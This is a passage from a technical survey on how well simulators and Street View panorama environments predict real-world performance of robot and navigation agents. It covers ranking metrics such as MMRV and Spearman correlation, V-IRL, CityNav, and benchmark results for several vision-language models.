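For a developer choosing the best policy, it matters more that a simulator ranks policies correctly than that it reproduces their exact scores. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, designed their set of simulated robot workspaces, SIMPLER, with this aim. They point out two weaknesses of Pearson correlation. First, it penalises a simulator for any departure from a straight line, even if the simulator ranks the policies perfectly. For example, if four policies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in reality and 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.9 in simulation, the correlation is only 0.80. Second, when the policies have similar real scores, small random differences can change the correlation drastically.

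Spearman correlation deals with the first weakness by using ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / [N(N² − 1)]

where N is now the number of policies and d_i is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality. A perfect match gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. However, swapping two policies that are one point apart in reality costs as much as swapping two that are 40 points apart.

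Li and colleagues therefore proposed the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by its cost in real performance. For every pair of policies, the violation v_ij is |y_i − y_j| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Then

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j v_ij

Each policy contributes its worst violation, and MMRV is the average of these. Zero is best.

Suppose policies A, B and C have real success rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and simulated rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, a violation of 0.2, which is the gap between their real success rates. It correctly ranks both above C, so the worst violations are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and MMRV is 0.4/3, or 0.133. Spearman correlation is 0.5. If A's real success rate were 0.51 instead of 0.7, Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but MMRV would fall to 0.007, because choosing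 B over A would lower the real success rate by only 0.01.

The two measures can disagree in practice. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares five VLAs in SIMPLER and on a real arm. When the team altered lighting and image quality, Spearman correlation was 0.7 and MMRV was 0.102. When they moved the objects, Spearman correlation was worse, at 0.3, but MMRV was better, at 0.056. SIMPLER's ranking was further from the real one in the second test, but the policies it misordered had real scores that were closer together.

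MMRV also has a weakness, because it can never exceed the gap between the best and worst real scores. If all the policies score within 5 percentage points of one another in reality, MMRV will be 0.05 or less even if the simulator reverses their order. A low value is therefore good evidence for the simulator only if the policies' real scores differ substantially. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), like several later papers, reports MMRV alongside Pearson correlation.

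### When the ranking is right and the scores are wrong

None of these measures shows whether the simulated success rates are correct. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, and 50%, 70% and 90% of the time in simulation. Pearson and Spearman correlation are both 1 and MMRV is 0, yet every simulated success rate is 30 points too high. The company would choose the best policy, but if it required 80% success in simulation before deployment, it would release a robot that fails on four trips out of ten.

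Mean absolute error detects this. It is the average size of the difference between the two scores:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |x_i − y_i|

In the example, it is 0.30. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies in generated video, also uses mean bias error, (1/N) Σ (x_i − y_i), which keeps the sign. If all the errors have the same sign and a similar size, a tester can correct for them by subtracting the bias. If the bias is close to zero but the mean absolute error is large, the simulator's scores are too high for some policies and too low for others, and no single correction will work.

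A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give biased scores. In *DREAM*, tests in simulated copies of a robot's workspace put three policies in the correct order on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. Reporting an error measure with the correlation makes such a gap visible. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports both, with a mean absolute error of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.97.

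All five measures improve for the nine navigation agents when sliding is off:

| Measure, from the rounded SPL scores | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| MMRV | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Mean bias error | +0.10 | −0.05 |

With sliding off, more than three quarters of the remaining error comes from the three agents that estimated depth from colour images. All three scored lower in simulation than in reality, perhaps because the depth estimator worked less well on rendered images than on real ones. A developer who used this simulator to choose between a depth camera and a depth estimator would underrate the estimator.

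A simulator can also predict one kind of score well and another poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies on a simulated and a real robot arm, in 12 matched combinations of policy and test condition with 30 rollouts each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, appeared in both settings, but their frequency in simulation did not predict their frequency in reality. A simulator validated for task success therefore needs separate validation for safety.

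### What each point represents

The meaning of a correlation coefficient depends on what each point on the plot represents, which can't be read from the coefficient itself. In the studies by Kadian and colleagues and Li and colleagues, each point is a policy. A high correlation therefore means that policies with better simulated scores tend to do better in reality, which a developer needs to know to choose between them.

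In other studies, each point in the correlation is a task. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 to handle cloth and bags in simulation, then tested it on six tasks in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The Spearman correlation was 0.94, which for six tasks means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of adjacent tasks. The simulator therefore shows which of these tasks are hard for π0.5 on the real robot, which could help a team decide where to collect more training data. The result doesn't show that the simulator would rank π0.5 correctly against another policy.

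Correlations across tasks also depend heavily on which tasks are included. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for one policy's success on general manipulation tasks, but 0.74 once precision tasks are added. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) likewise found the largest gaps on tasks such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes. Its Spearman correlations over six shared tasks were only 0.18 to 0.58.

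Some teams pool policies and tasks on one plot, which can hide a complete failure to rank policies. Suppose policies A and B each attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| Task and policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy task, B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard task, A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hard task, B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The simulator ranks the wrong policy higher on both tasks, yet the correlation across the four points is 0.96 because the tasks differ much more than the policies do. *H2RBench* pools 16 combinations of method and task in this way, on the grounds that four methods per task are too few for a stable rank correlation. It also calculates MMRV separately for each task, which avoids the worst of this problem. With the largest number of human demonstrations, MMRV was 0 for picking and placing objects but 0.171 for stacking them, a difference that isn't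 visible in the pooled correlation of 0.89.

Points may also be versions of the same policy at different stages of training. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* plots final and intermediate versions of four policies. This gives a useful range of scores without designing new policies, but a half-trained network is usually easy to tell from a finished one, so a simulator could do well on such a plot and still fail to distinguish two finished policies of similar quality. In other work, the points are individual trials of a single policy, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which aims to combine simulated and real trials into one estimate.

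A developer who wants to improve a policy may care most about its weaknesses. For this purpose, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* defines a sensitivity score for each policy and each type of change to the test, such as new lighting or unfamiliar objects:

I = (S_best − S) / (S_best − S_worst)

S is the policy's success rate under that change, and S_best and S_worst are its highest and lowest success rates across all the types of change. The most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. The team compared the scores from simulation with those from reality. In the real trials, unfamiliar objects lowered success rates the most on average, followed by moved objects. One of the three simulators, VLA-Arena, overstated the effect of moving objects and understated that of unfamiliar ones, so a developer who relied on it might have worked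 on the wrong problem.

### How many policies and trials

A team can easily reduce the random error in its simulated scores by running more simulated trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a first comparison that used the same starting positions in simulation and reality, which left few trials per policy and wide confidence intervals. With 200 simulated starts per policy, the intervals narrowed and the correlation stabilized. But extra simulated trials don't reduce the random error in the real scores. In the study by Kadian and colleagues, each agent's real success rate came from 45 runs, so its standard error could be as high as 7 percentage points.

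Extra runs also can't make up for having too few policies. With three policies, as in *DREAM*, Fisher's method can't produce an interval because n − 3 is zero, and a simulator that ranked the policies at random would get the order right one time in six. For a correlation of 0.875, the 95% interval would run from 0.71 to 0.95 with 20 policies, and from 0.79 to 0.93 with 50. At the LoCoBot study's rate of 4.5 hours of robot time per policy, testing 50 policies would take 225 hours.

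## Building a city from street panoramas and maps

A collection of street panoramas becomes an environment once a program can show the view in any direction and move the agent to a neighbouring panorama. Google Street View already has the images and the links between them, so a developer can place an agent in a real city without modelling any buildings. This environment can test whether an agent recognises a café's sign and takes the right turning, but not whether a robot can drive the route.

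### Panoramas, links and gaze

A panorama graph has a node for each panorama and an edge for each permitted move. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this to a graph G = (V, E), where V contains only junctions and E contains the street segments between them, each with a length ℓ(e). At a junction, the agent sees one photograph for each street it could take. It chooses a street and always arrives at the other end, without seeing anything in between.

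Inside a panorama, the agent can turn its gaze without moving. Each request to Google for a street image specifies a location and three angles: heading, the compass direction (0 to 360 degrees); pitch, the tilt (−90 to 90 degrees); and field of view, the width of the picture (20 to 120 degrees). According to *Supplementary Materials for V-IRL*, by Yang, Ding and colleagues, reducing the field of view works like a zoom lens, so a distant sign gains real detail. A tester can restore an earlier moment exactly using only the panorama and these angles, then try a different action.

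Agents usually see only part of each panorama. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each view is 1920 by 1080 pixels and by default spans 90 degrees horizontally and about 59 degrees vertically. An agent that turns full circle without tilting therefore sees 49% of the sphere around it (sin 29.4°), and most agents looked at less.

Two benchmarks separate a model's ability to look for evidence from its ability to interpret what is in view. *ERGeoBench* (2026) tests models in three conditions: with a single fixed view, with the whole panorama at once, and as agents that have to turn, tilt and zoom. A model that does well with the whole panorama but badly as an agent has trouble finding the evidence. *GeoAgent* (2026) has a similar control for movement at 1,200 locations. The model gets a single image containing four views from the starting point and four from one step ahead,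 and must answer without exploring.

Research on navigating street panoramas predates today's language models. In StreetLearn (2018), agents had to reach a goal in Street View, and in Touchdown (2019) they followed written directions along routes of about 350 metres through Manhattan. Dalal and colleagues argue that older datasets of this kind have short routes, cover only one or two cities, and have probably appeared in the training data of current models.

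### How V-IRL moves an agent

V-IRL (2024) extended this kind of test to any city with Street View coverage. A V-IRL agent starts from a pair of coordinates. Google has photographs at only some points, so the program first moves the agent to the nearest panorama, an operation that Yang and colleagues call "relocate". An agent placed in a courtyard may end up on the road outside.

Next, the program has to find out where the agent can go. Google's developer services did not list the neighbouring panoramas, so the team read the moves from the Street View web page:

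1. The program opens the page in a browser that it controls through Selenium, a tool for automating websites.
2. It finds the clickable element for each direction and calculates its compass heading from the "transform" attribute in the page's code.
3. It fetches a street image for each heading, and the agent chooses one.
4. It clicks on the matching element, and the page loads the next panorama.
5. It reads the agent's new coordinates from a display that the team added to the page.

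However, the page showed only some of the possible directions, and agents often could not reach their destinations. The team therefore added a grid search, which runs "relocate" on many points around the agent and keeps the places where it finds a panorama. This finds more moves but is much slower because it needs many requests to Google. V-IRL combines the two methods.

A missing link can distort a test, because an agent that knows the right turning may be unable to take it. Dalal and colleagues also found false dead ends and one-way links in the Street View graph, and their program removes the dead ends and adds the missing reverse links. Testers should make such repairs before comparing agents, then keep the graph fixed so that every agent has the same choices. V-IRL's web method also depends on the layout of a page that Google can change. The code's changelog ends in April 2024, so anyone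 reusing it should first check that it still finds the right moves.

How an agent chooses its direction depends on the task. If it has an address, the program gets a route from Google and takes the link that leads best towards the next point on that route. If it has to search a district, the program lists every panorama in the district and plans an efficient order to visit them. If it has written directions, it looks at eight views around it, a vision model identifies which landmarks from the directions are visible, and the language model GPT-4 chooses the next action.

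### Matching a photograph to a shop

An agent that sees a café also needs to know which café it is. V-IRL finds out with the same 3D wedge, or frustum, that supplies its answer key, and takes the nearest place record inside it. The horizontal edges of the wedge follow from ordinary camera geometry. If the picture is W pixels wide, with heading h and field of view F, a point x pixels from its left edge lies in the direction

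h + arctan[(2x/W − 1) × tan(F/2)]

Suppose the camera faces north with a 90-degree field of view, the picture is 640 pixels wide, and the box runs from pixel 400 to pixel 480. The wedge extends from 14 to 27 degrees east of north. It is about 6.6 metres wide 30 metres from the camera, but only 2.2 metres wide at 10 metres. A place record is a single point, so an error of a few metres in its position can put a nearby café outside the wedge. The program will then match the box to a more distant shop or to nothing.

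To reduce such errors, Yang and colleagues automatically removed places too far from any panorama to be visible, places with no reviews (which may have closed), and photographs that probably did not show a shopfront. They then checked more than 10% of each benchmark by hand and found error rates of 3.8% for recognising places in close-up photographs, 6.3% for finding them in street views and 7.1% for navigation. A score a few points below 100% may therefore be due as much to errors in the benchmark as to the agent's mistakes.

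One V-IRL agent, which looked for rubbish bins along set routes, was correct much more often in both test cities when it could turn and zoom its camera towards each possible bin. In Hong Kong, 63% of its reports were correct with the adjustable camera, compared with 10% without it. In New York, the figures were 71% and 30%. The samples were very small, and the 63% represents only five correct reports out of eight.

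### The V-IRL benchmarks and the oracle comparison

Yang and colleagues tested vision models in 14 districts of 12 cities on six continents. The models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest. The best system for finding places in street views detected 24% of them, averaged over 20 types of place. The best model for classifying close-up photographs into 96 types of place was right 41% of the time.

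Results were weaker in Tokyo, Hong Kong, Buenos Aires and Lagos on all three tasks that the team compared by city. The team suggests that non-English signs lowered results in the first three cities, and that results were weak in Lagos because its streets look unlike those of wealthier cities. Both explanations are plausible, but the cities also differ in building density, types of business and the quality of map records, and the benchmarks did not vary these factors separately.

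In the navigation benchmark, agents followed written directions such as "turn left at the intersection with a Starbucks" and had to stop within 25 metres of the destination to succeed. On the full set of routes, an "oracle" that got the names of nearby landmarks from Google's map records succeeded 88% of the time. An agent that spotted landmarks with CLIP, a vision model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, succeeded 22% of the time.

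Both agents had the same directions, the same streets and the same language model to choose their actions. They differed only in the source of their landmark information, so the 66-point difference shows how much one agent lost by having to recognise landmarks in photographs. The oracle's failures came from the language model, which sometimes had the agent keep walking despite clear information that it had arrived.

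A better vision model might not recover all 66 points. The oracle's records could include a shop not visible from the street, such as the Apple Store hidden behind a steel wall. The directions also came from a program that took landmarks from map data, so the oracle looked up names in much the same records they came from. A person's directions might mention "the blue awning", which the records don't contain.

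The CLIP agent reached the stopping point on 61% of routes but stopped correctly on only 22%, so about half of its failures came from not recognising the destination. Anderson and colleagues recommended requiring agents to signal their arrival in order to expose this mistake.

The team tested most vision models on only 18 routes to save money. CLIP succeeded on 44% of these, twice its rate on the full set. With so few routes, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 25% to 66%, so the small set can reveal only large differences between models.

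### Training in New York, testing elsewhere

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) later used V-IRL as a training environment in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They collected 1,000 routes in New York and used them to compare two ways of training an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy an expert's actions. In reinforcement learning, it tried actions and received a reward of 1 for a correct one, −1 for a wrong one, and a larger penalty for failing to detect landmarks. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training.

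The team then tested the models on V-IRL's 18 routes, two in each of nine cities. The starting model completed 3 of them. After reinforcement learning it completed 14, or 77.8%, whereas further supervised training reduced the number to 2. The previous best result was 44%, which Yang and colleagues reported for CLIP with GPT-4. Even with only 18 routes, the difference between 14 and 2 is too large to explain by chance in the choice of routes.

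The comparison with the earlier 44% is less certain because Chu and colleagues changed the environment. They removed the separate landmark detector, stopped live requests to Google and shortened long straight stretches. They also added a verifier, a program that checks every action against the expert's and flags errors to the model. It allows up to two attempts and moves on only after a correct action. The model therefore never has to recover from a wrong turn, and its mistakes can't compound as they would on a real street.

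Another experiment tested whether the models had learned to navigate or only to use one set of commands. The models were trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and tested with relative ones, such as "slightly left". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct actions from 35.7% to 45.0%, while supervised training lowered it to 2.5%. However, neither model completed more than 1% of whole routes with the new commands. If 45% of actions are correct and a route needs ten, the chance of getting them all right is about 0.03%, assuming that errors are independent. A delivery robot's controls differ far more from compass words than "slightly left" does, so a model moved to a robot would probably need more training.

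### Finding a destination without directions

Dalal and colleagues made navigation harder by removing the directions. Their benchmark, CityNav, gives an agent the name of a destination, such as One World Trade Center, and photographs of the streets at each junction. The agent has no map, coordinates or Internet access, so it has to work out where it is from signs and buildings, then use what it learned about the city in training to find the destination.

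There are 100 routes in each of four cities. The team chose starting points with a program that wanders away from a seed location. At a junction, it picks street i with probability

P(i) = exp(cos θ_i / T) / Σ_k exp(cos θ_k / T)

where θ_i is the angle between the street and the desired direction. When T is large, all streets are almost equally likely. The program lowers T as it gets further away, so its early steps are varied and its later ones lead more directly outwards. It also reduces the probability of returning to places it has already visited.

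The team's method, Verbalization of Path, makes the model write down the destination's exact location, its own estimated location, and walking directions between them before it acts. The agent also keeps a short summary of its progress, a list of past decisions, and a record of earlier visits to each junction. With GPT-4.1 in New York, the success rate was 15% without any of these aids, 35% with the memory aids alone, 66% when the model also wrote down the destination's address, and 92% with the full method. The model evidently already contained much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it without prompting.

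| City | Average route | Average decisions | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with memory and Verbalization of Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.8 km | 44 | 54% | 94% |
| Vienna | 2.1 km | 60 | 11% | 56% |
| Tokyo | 1.9 km | 80 | 10% | 30% |
| São Paulo | 2.0 km | 55 | 7% | 29% |

The method helped in every city, but New York was much easier than the others. It has a regular grid and plenty of English signs, and more has probably been written about its streets than about those of most cities. Tokyo has Japanese signs, narrow alleys and almost twice as many decisions per route, so its low score can't be attributed to language alone.

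These success rates are not comparable with V-IRL's. In CityNav, a run succeeds as soon as the agent crosses a boundary that the team drew around the destination, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that it has arrived. It is also allowed up to 150 decisions, so it can wander and still succeed. In Vienna, GPT-5 reached 56% of its destinations even though only 55% of its decisions brought it closer to them.

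The published SPL scores, which are meant to penalise detours, contain errors or follow a different formula from the one in the paper. SPL cannot exceed the success rate, because each successful run adds at most 1 to the total. Yet OpenAI's o3 without the aids has a success rate of 48% and an SPL of 0.490 in New York, and GPT-4.1 has a success rate of 2% and an SPL of 0.037 in Vienna. The success rates are therefore safer to compare.

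CityNav is a severe test of knowledge about cities, but a delivery robot normally has satellite positioning and a map. The most relevant result for the robot's developer may be that agents coped badly when they misjudged their position. Some went in loops in Tokyo, and others stuck to their original plan when the photographs contradicted it. A robot could make similar mistakes when tall buildings disturb its satellite signal.

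### Searching for things out of view

The newest scores come from *GeoGuesser Bench*, published in November 2026. Mao and colleagues tested 23 vision-language models on 282 tasks, in a Street View environment that runs offline. Some tasks, as in the online game GeoGuessr, require the agent to give the coordinates of its starting point. If its answer is d kilometres away, it scores

S(d) = 5000 × exp(−10d/D)

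where D is about 14,917 kilometres. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points on 42 locations from the game's world championships, equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two expert players in each round averaged 4,770 points, or 70 kilometres. The players had only a minute per round, but they could mark their guess on a map, whereas the models had to state coordinates.

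Agents found exploring much harder. In 80 tasks, they had to find an object that was near the start but not visible in the first view, then identify it, read it or count others like it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro tied for the best score, 35.0%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 tied for the best score on naming the street, city, state or country, 62.5%.

Across the 23 models, skill at locating themselves only weakly predicted skill at finding objects (Spearman correlation 0.39, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.69). GPT-5.4 ranked third at locating itself on the team's selected set of places but tied for 18th at finding objects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on the championship locations when it could not move (4,646 points) than when it could. An interactive environment therefore doesn't necessarily test exploration, and developers should check whether an agent that stays still can pass.

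Mao and colleagues also examined why four of the models failed. On the object-finding tasks, 60% of failures involved poor spatial reasoning or planning, such as losing track of places already explored, and 35% involved misreading the images. In V-IRL, by contrast, the main weakness was recognising landmarks. Better vision models may explain the difference, but the tasks also differ, and language models classified most of the failures.

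The 35% figure may understate what the models could do with more steps. Agents had 40 steps, and 28.5% of object-finding attempts reached that limit without an answer. These tasks also have no human score, so it is unclear how many a person would solve in 40 steps.

Long searches also use many tokens, because the model processes every earlier picture again at each step. For Gemini 3 Flash, the input grew from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth. Replacing the text history with a short summary and a few key pictures cut the main model's token use by 57% on these tasks, and the success rate stayed at 24%.

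### What a street graph can't test

| Aspect of the street | In a panorama graph | Use to the developer of a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and buildings | Real, as they looked on one day | Shows whether the model recognises the café |
| Layout | Real junctions, apart from missing or faulty links | Shows whether it takes the right turnings |
| Movement | Jumps between fixed camera positions | No evidence about steering, braking or delay |
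| People and traffic | Frozen, and often different in the next panorama | No evidence about avoiding them |
| Contact | None | No evidence about kerbs, slopes or doors |
| The present | Missing | No evidence about new shops or today's roadworks |

Environments with continuous motion need a 3D scene, or a video model that generates views between and beyond the panoramas. A street graph omits some difficulties even for recognition and route choice. The pictures are mostly sharp daylight views from a car-mounted camera, whereas a delivery robot's camera is close to the ground and may be wet or shaking. V-IRL's 25-metre threshold is far too loose for a robot that has to find a door.

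Only real-world trials could show how much these differences matter. The four studies that ran agents through street graphs, by Yang, Chu, Dalal, Mao and their colleagues, report no trial of the same agents on foot or on a robot. Chu and colleagues state that they did no real-world deployment. How well scores in these environments predict performance on real streets is therefore unknown, and a developer can't assume that the agent with the best score would also do best there.

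A person with a phone could run a first paired test without a robot. They would walk the CityNav routes, photograph the available streets at each junction, and follow the agent's choices. A team could test several agents this way and compare their rankings on the street with their rankings in the panoramas. The test would capture changes in signs, weather and camera height, but not the difficulties of driving.

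### Privacy, coverage and licensing

Street photographs include people who did not agree to appear in a test. Google blurs faces and number plates, and Yang and colleagues point out that V-IRL uses only images Google already makes available. But blurring does not hide someone's clothes or home, and it removes information a robot would have on the street, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at it.

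Mao and colleagues' map of test locations has large gaps in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, mainly because Street View has few or no images there. A company that plans to deploy robots in a city without coverage has to collect its own images to run these tests. Good results in New York are weak evidence that the robots will do well elsewhere, because scores fell so much in other cities.

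Licensing may be the greatest obstacle. Yang and colleagues stated in 2024 that V-IRL complied with Google's licence, but a new project has to follow the current terms. For customers billed in the European Economic Area, these prohibit downloading map content in bulk, or storing or rehosting it outside Google's services. The ban on copying explicitly includes business names, addresses and reviews. Customers also may not use the content to improve AI models, "including to train, test, validate or fine-tune the models". A researcher who only compares finished models could argue that this does not improve them, but relying on that argument would be unwise because the clause lists testing.

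Another clause bans using coordinates from Google's place records for "point-in-polygon analysis", which means checking whether a point lies inside a shape. V-IRL appears to do this when it matches shops to photographs, because it checks which place records fall inside a wedge.

The rules are similar for customers outside the European Economic Area, where Google's service terms refer to a "prohibition on model training" in the main agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the same clause on AI models from Google's general terms. The service terms do allow customers to store a panorama's identification number, and to keep the coordinates of places for up to 30 days.

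These rules make it difficult to repeat a test exactly. A benchmark that distributes only panorama IDs depends on Google continuing to supply the same panoramas. Mao and colleagues plan to release their benchmark with the panoramas included, which would avoid this problem, but a developer working under the standard terms would need Google's permission to do the same. Developers can instead film the streets themselves, as the *360CityArena* team did in Akihabara, but they then have to protect the privacy of everyone in the footage.

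## Building a city in which an agent can move continuously

In a panorama graph such as V-IRL's, an agent jumps from one camera position to the next and can't bump into anything on the way. Continuous motion needs either video filmed along every street or a 3D model of the streets. A team can get the model from a government survey or reconstruct it from photographs and laser scans.

### Filming every street

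Video maps of streets go back to an analogue prototype from the 1980s. *Building Movie Map* (Aizawa, 2020) revived the idea with 360-degree cameras. Software places the frames on a map, detects the intersections and cuts the videos there, so a viewer can choose a street at each intersection. In a user study, people looking for a landmark had a better experience with the video than with Street View's widely spaced panoramas.

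*Building and Evaluating a Realistic Virtual World for Large Scale Urban Exploration* (2025) turns such footage into a virtual world without a 3D model of the city. The world consists mainly of a ground plane, an avatar and spheres that display the video. *360CityArena* tests agents in a world of this kind set in Akihabara. It links 602 clips over 85 streets into a graph of 193 nodes and 305 edges, covering an area of about 750 by 650 metres. The team filmed each street in both directions, so there are about two clips per edge.

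Motion is smooth within a clip, but the agent can't leave the filmed path, for example to walk around a parked bicycle. The view jumps when the agent moves from one clip to the next. These moves made up 11.3% of the agents' actions, and the team found no sign that the jumps caused failures.

The benchmark has 25 tasks of each of seven types. These are the average scores for people and for the two best models:

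| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the starting point on a grid map | 68% | 12% | 8% |
| Find a landmark from its name | 64% | 28% | 16% |
| Find a landmark from a photograph | 92% | 36% | 48% |
| Reach a point marked on a map | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow written directions | 88% | 8% | 8% |
| Count objects | 45.2% | 24% | 2.4% |
| Name the shop next to or opposite another | 92% | 12% | 32% |
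| Average | 77.3% | 17.1% | 16.3% |

The two models' averages differ by only one or two tasks out of 175, which is too few to rank them. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the newest ones. Google, for instance, has since released Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 17.1% therefore reflects what older models could do, and a current model might do much better.

The human score comes from five students who already knew Akihabara. A stranger would probably do worse, especially at working out the starting point. The rules may also have lowered the models' scores. A run ends after 50 steps, or when the agent moves away from the goal five times in a row, which could cut short a sensible detour round a block. People still led the best model by more than 36 percentage points when the team accepted any stopping point within 30 metres, so strict arrival thresholds don't explain the gap.

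One pair of runs shows how a model can fail without misreading a sign. GPT-5 had to find a restaurant called Jonathan's. With only the name, it guessed that the restaurant was above a nearby shop and looked up and down until it ran out of steps. It walked past the shop and reached the restaurant at step 29 when it was given a photograph showing the restaurant on a street corner.

Showing GPT-5 its position on a map didn't help. It solved 8 of the 25 tasks about neighbouring shops with the map and 12 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that the model could match the map to the street in front of it.

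### Loading a government survey

An agent can leave the filmed path only if the environment has solid geometry. *EmbodiedCity* (2024) presents a 3D simulation based on a real city's buildings and roads. For *UrbanGround*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2026) loaded official survey data for all of Hong Kong into the Unity game engine.

The Hong Kong government publishes a 3D mesh of the territory, made from aerial photographs taken at an angle. Unity loads this mesh in tiles as the agent moves. Each tile provides both the picture and the collision surface, so a wall that the agent can see will also stop it. A second government dataset maps the pedestrian network in 3D, including footbridges and ramps. The agent can walk off this network, but the program records when it does. The simulation also includes rain, fog, changing daylight and animated pedestrians.

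An appendix compares the Hong Kong environment with eight others. V-IRL and two similar benchmarks have real geography but no continuous motion. MetaUrban and two versions of SimWorld have continuous motion and collisions, but their layouts don't come from a real city. Virtual Community has all three, as does the Hong Kong environment, which is the only one of the nine with a 3D pedestrian network. The comparison lists features but doesn't measure how accurately any environment reproduces its city.

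Aerial photographs are also a weak source of the street-level detail a pavement robot needs. An aircraft gets a poor view of shopfronts under canopies, and its photographs may not capture a low kerb. The models could read many signs in the mesh, but that doesn't show how closely the mesh matches the street at robot height.

### Short trips and long ones

Ju and colleagues tested 12 models on 810 tasks in five levels. At each step, the model sees the view from the agent's position and chooses an action, such as walking forward for up to two seconds or opening a map. The model has 150 steps per task, and human testers completed every task within the same limit. For most trips to a single named destination, the agent succeeds if it ends within 15 metres of it.

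| Level and task | Tasks | GPT-5.6-Luna | Claude Opus 5 | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise places | 80 | 78.8% | 91.3% | 75.0–93.8% |
| 1. Judge directions | 60 | 48.3% | 58.3% | 23.3–58.3% |
| 1. Explore nearby to answer a question | 80 | 58.8% | 82.5% | 46.3–82.5% |
| 2. Reach a visible destination | 80 | 81.3% | 48.8% | 15.0–81.3% |
| 2. Reach a distant destination | 80 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0–5.0% |
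| 2. Follow written directions | 50 | 16.0% | 30.0% | 6.0–42.0% |
| 2. Obey limits on the route | 30 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0–6.7% |
| 3. Find a type of place | 60 | 26.7% | 30.0% | 8.3–36.7% |
| 3. Infer the destination from a need | 60 | 10.0% | 11.7% | 3.3–15.0% |
| 4. Make several visits at set times | 60 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0–3.3% |
| 4. Make several visits in any order | 60 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0–3.3% |
| 5. Reroute after a closure | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0–3.3% |
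| 5. Walk among pedestrians | 80 | 0% | 2.5% | 0–3.8% |

Even at short range, answering questions and moving are largely separate skills. Across the 12 models, the Spearman correlation between overall accuracy on the level 1 questions and success at reaching a visible destination is 0.18. Claude Opus 5 answered the most questions correctly but reached fewer than half of the visible destinations. A developer who chose a model by its answers about street photographs could easily choose one that navigates poorly.

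Success rates fall most sharply between visible and distant destinations. GPT-5.6-Luna reached 65 of 80 visible destinations but only 4 of 80 distant ones, or 5%. If a long trip were equivalent to five short ones and errors were independent, the model would succeed about 36% of the time (0.813⁵). Under the same assumption of independent errors, a 5% success rate would correspond to 14 or 15 short trips, yet the long routes cover only a few city blocks.

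On long trips, the destination is also out of sight at the start and the agent has to use the map, so part of the drop in success may come from poor map reading. But distance itself seems to matter, because success was also lower for farther destinations within the short-trip tasks.

The models often set off in the right direction, and more than half of the long trips ended closer to the destination than they began. But GPT-5.5 completed none of its 80 long trips and tended to approach the destination, then move away again. On average, the remaining distance was 67.3% of the original at the model's closest recorded point and 98.9% at the end of the trip. In one run, the model found a ramp and crossed a complicated footbridge correctly. In another, it walked into the road towards its goal, met an obstacle in the middle and kept trying to go forward.

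The level 5 success rates add little, because the tasks with pedestrians are long trips, which the models nearly always failed even without pedestrians. The safety records are more useful. The agent collided with a pedestrian in 76% to 90% of trips, depending on the model, and respected the road closure in only 10% to 47%. The controls may have caused some of the collisions, since a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres during a two-second action, and the model can't react until the action ends. However, the simulation pauses while the model thinks, an advantage no real robot has.

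### Reconstructing streets from video and scans

*Vid2Sim* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built 30 street scenes, each from a 15-second clip of a web video filmed by someone walking with a hand-held camera. Software estimates the camera's position in every frame, and Gaussian splatting rebuilds the scene. Depth estimates from single images help to put surfaces in the right place. The team then extracts an invisible mesh to handle collisions, while the splats provide the robot's camera view. Pedestrians added to the scenes walk between random points.

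The ground in these scenes is a flat plane, because uneven patches in the reconstruction would have disturbed the simulated robot. The team shakes the camera at random to imitate bumps, but the robot never climbs a ramp and probably never meets a kerb.

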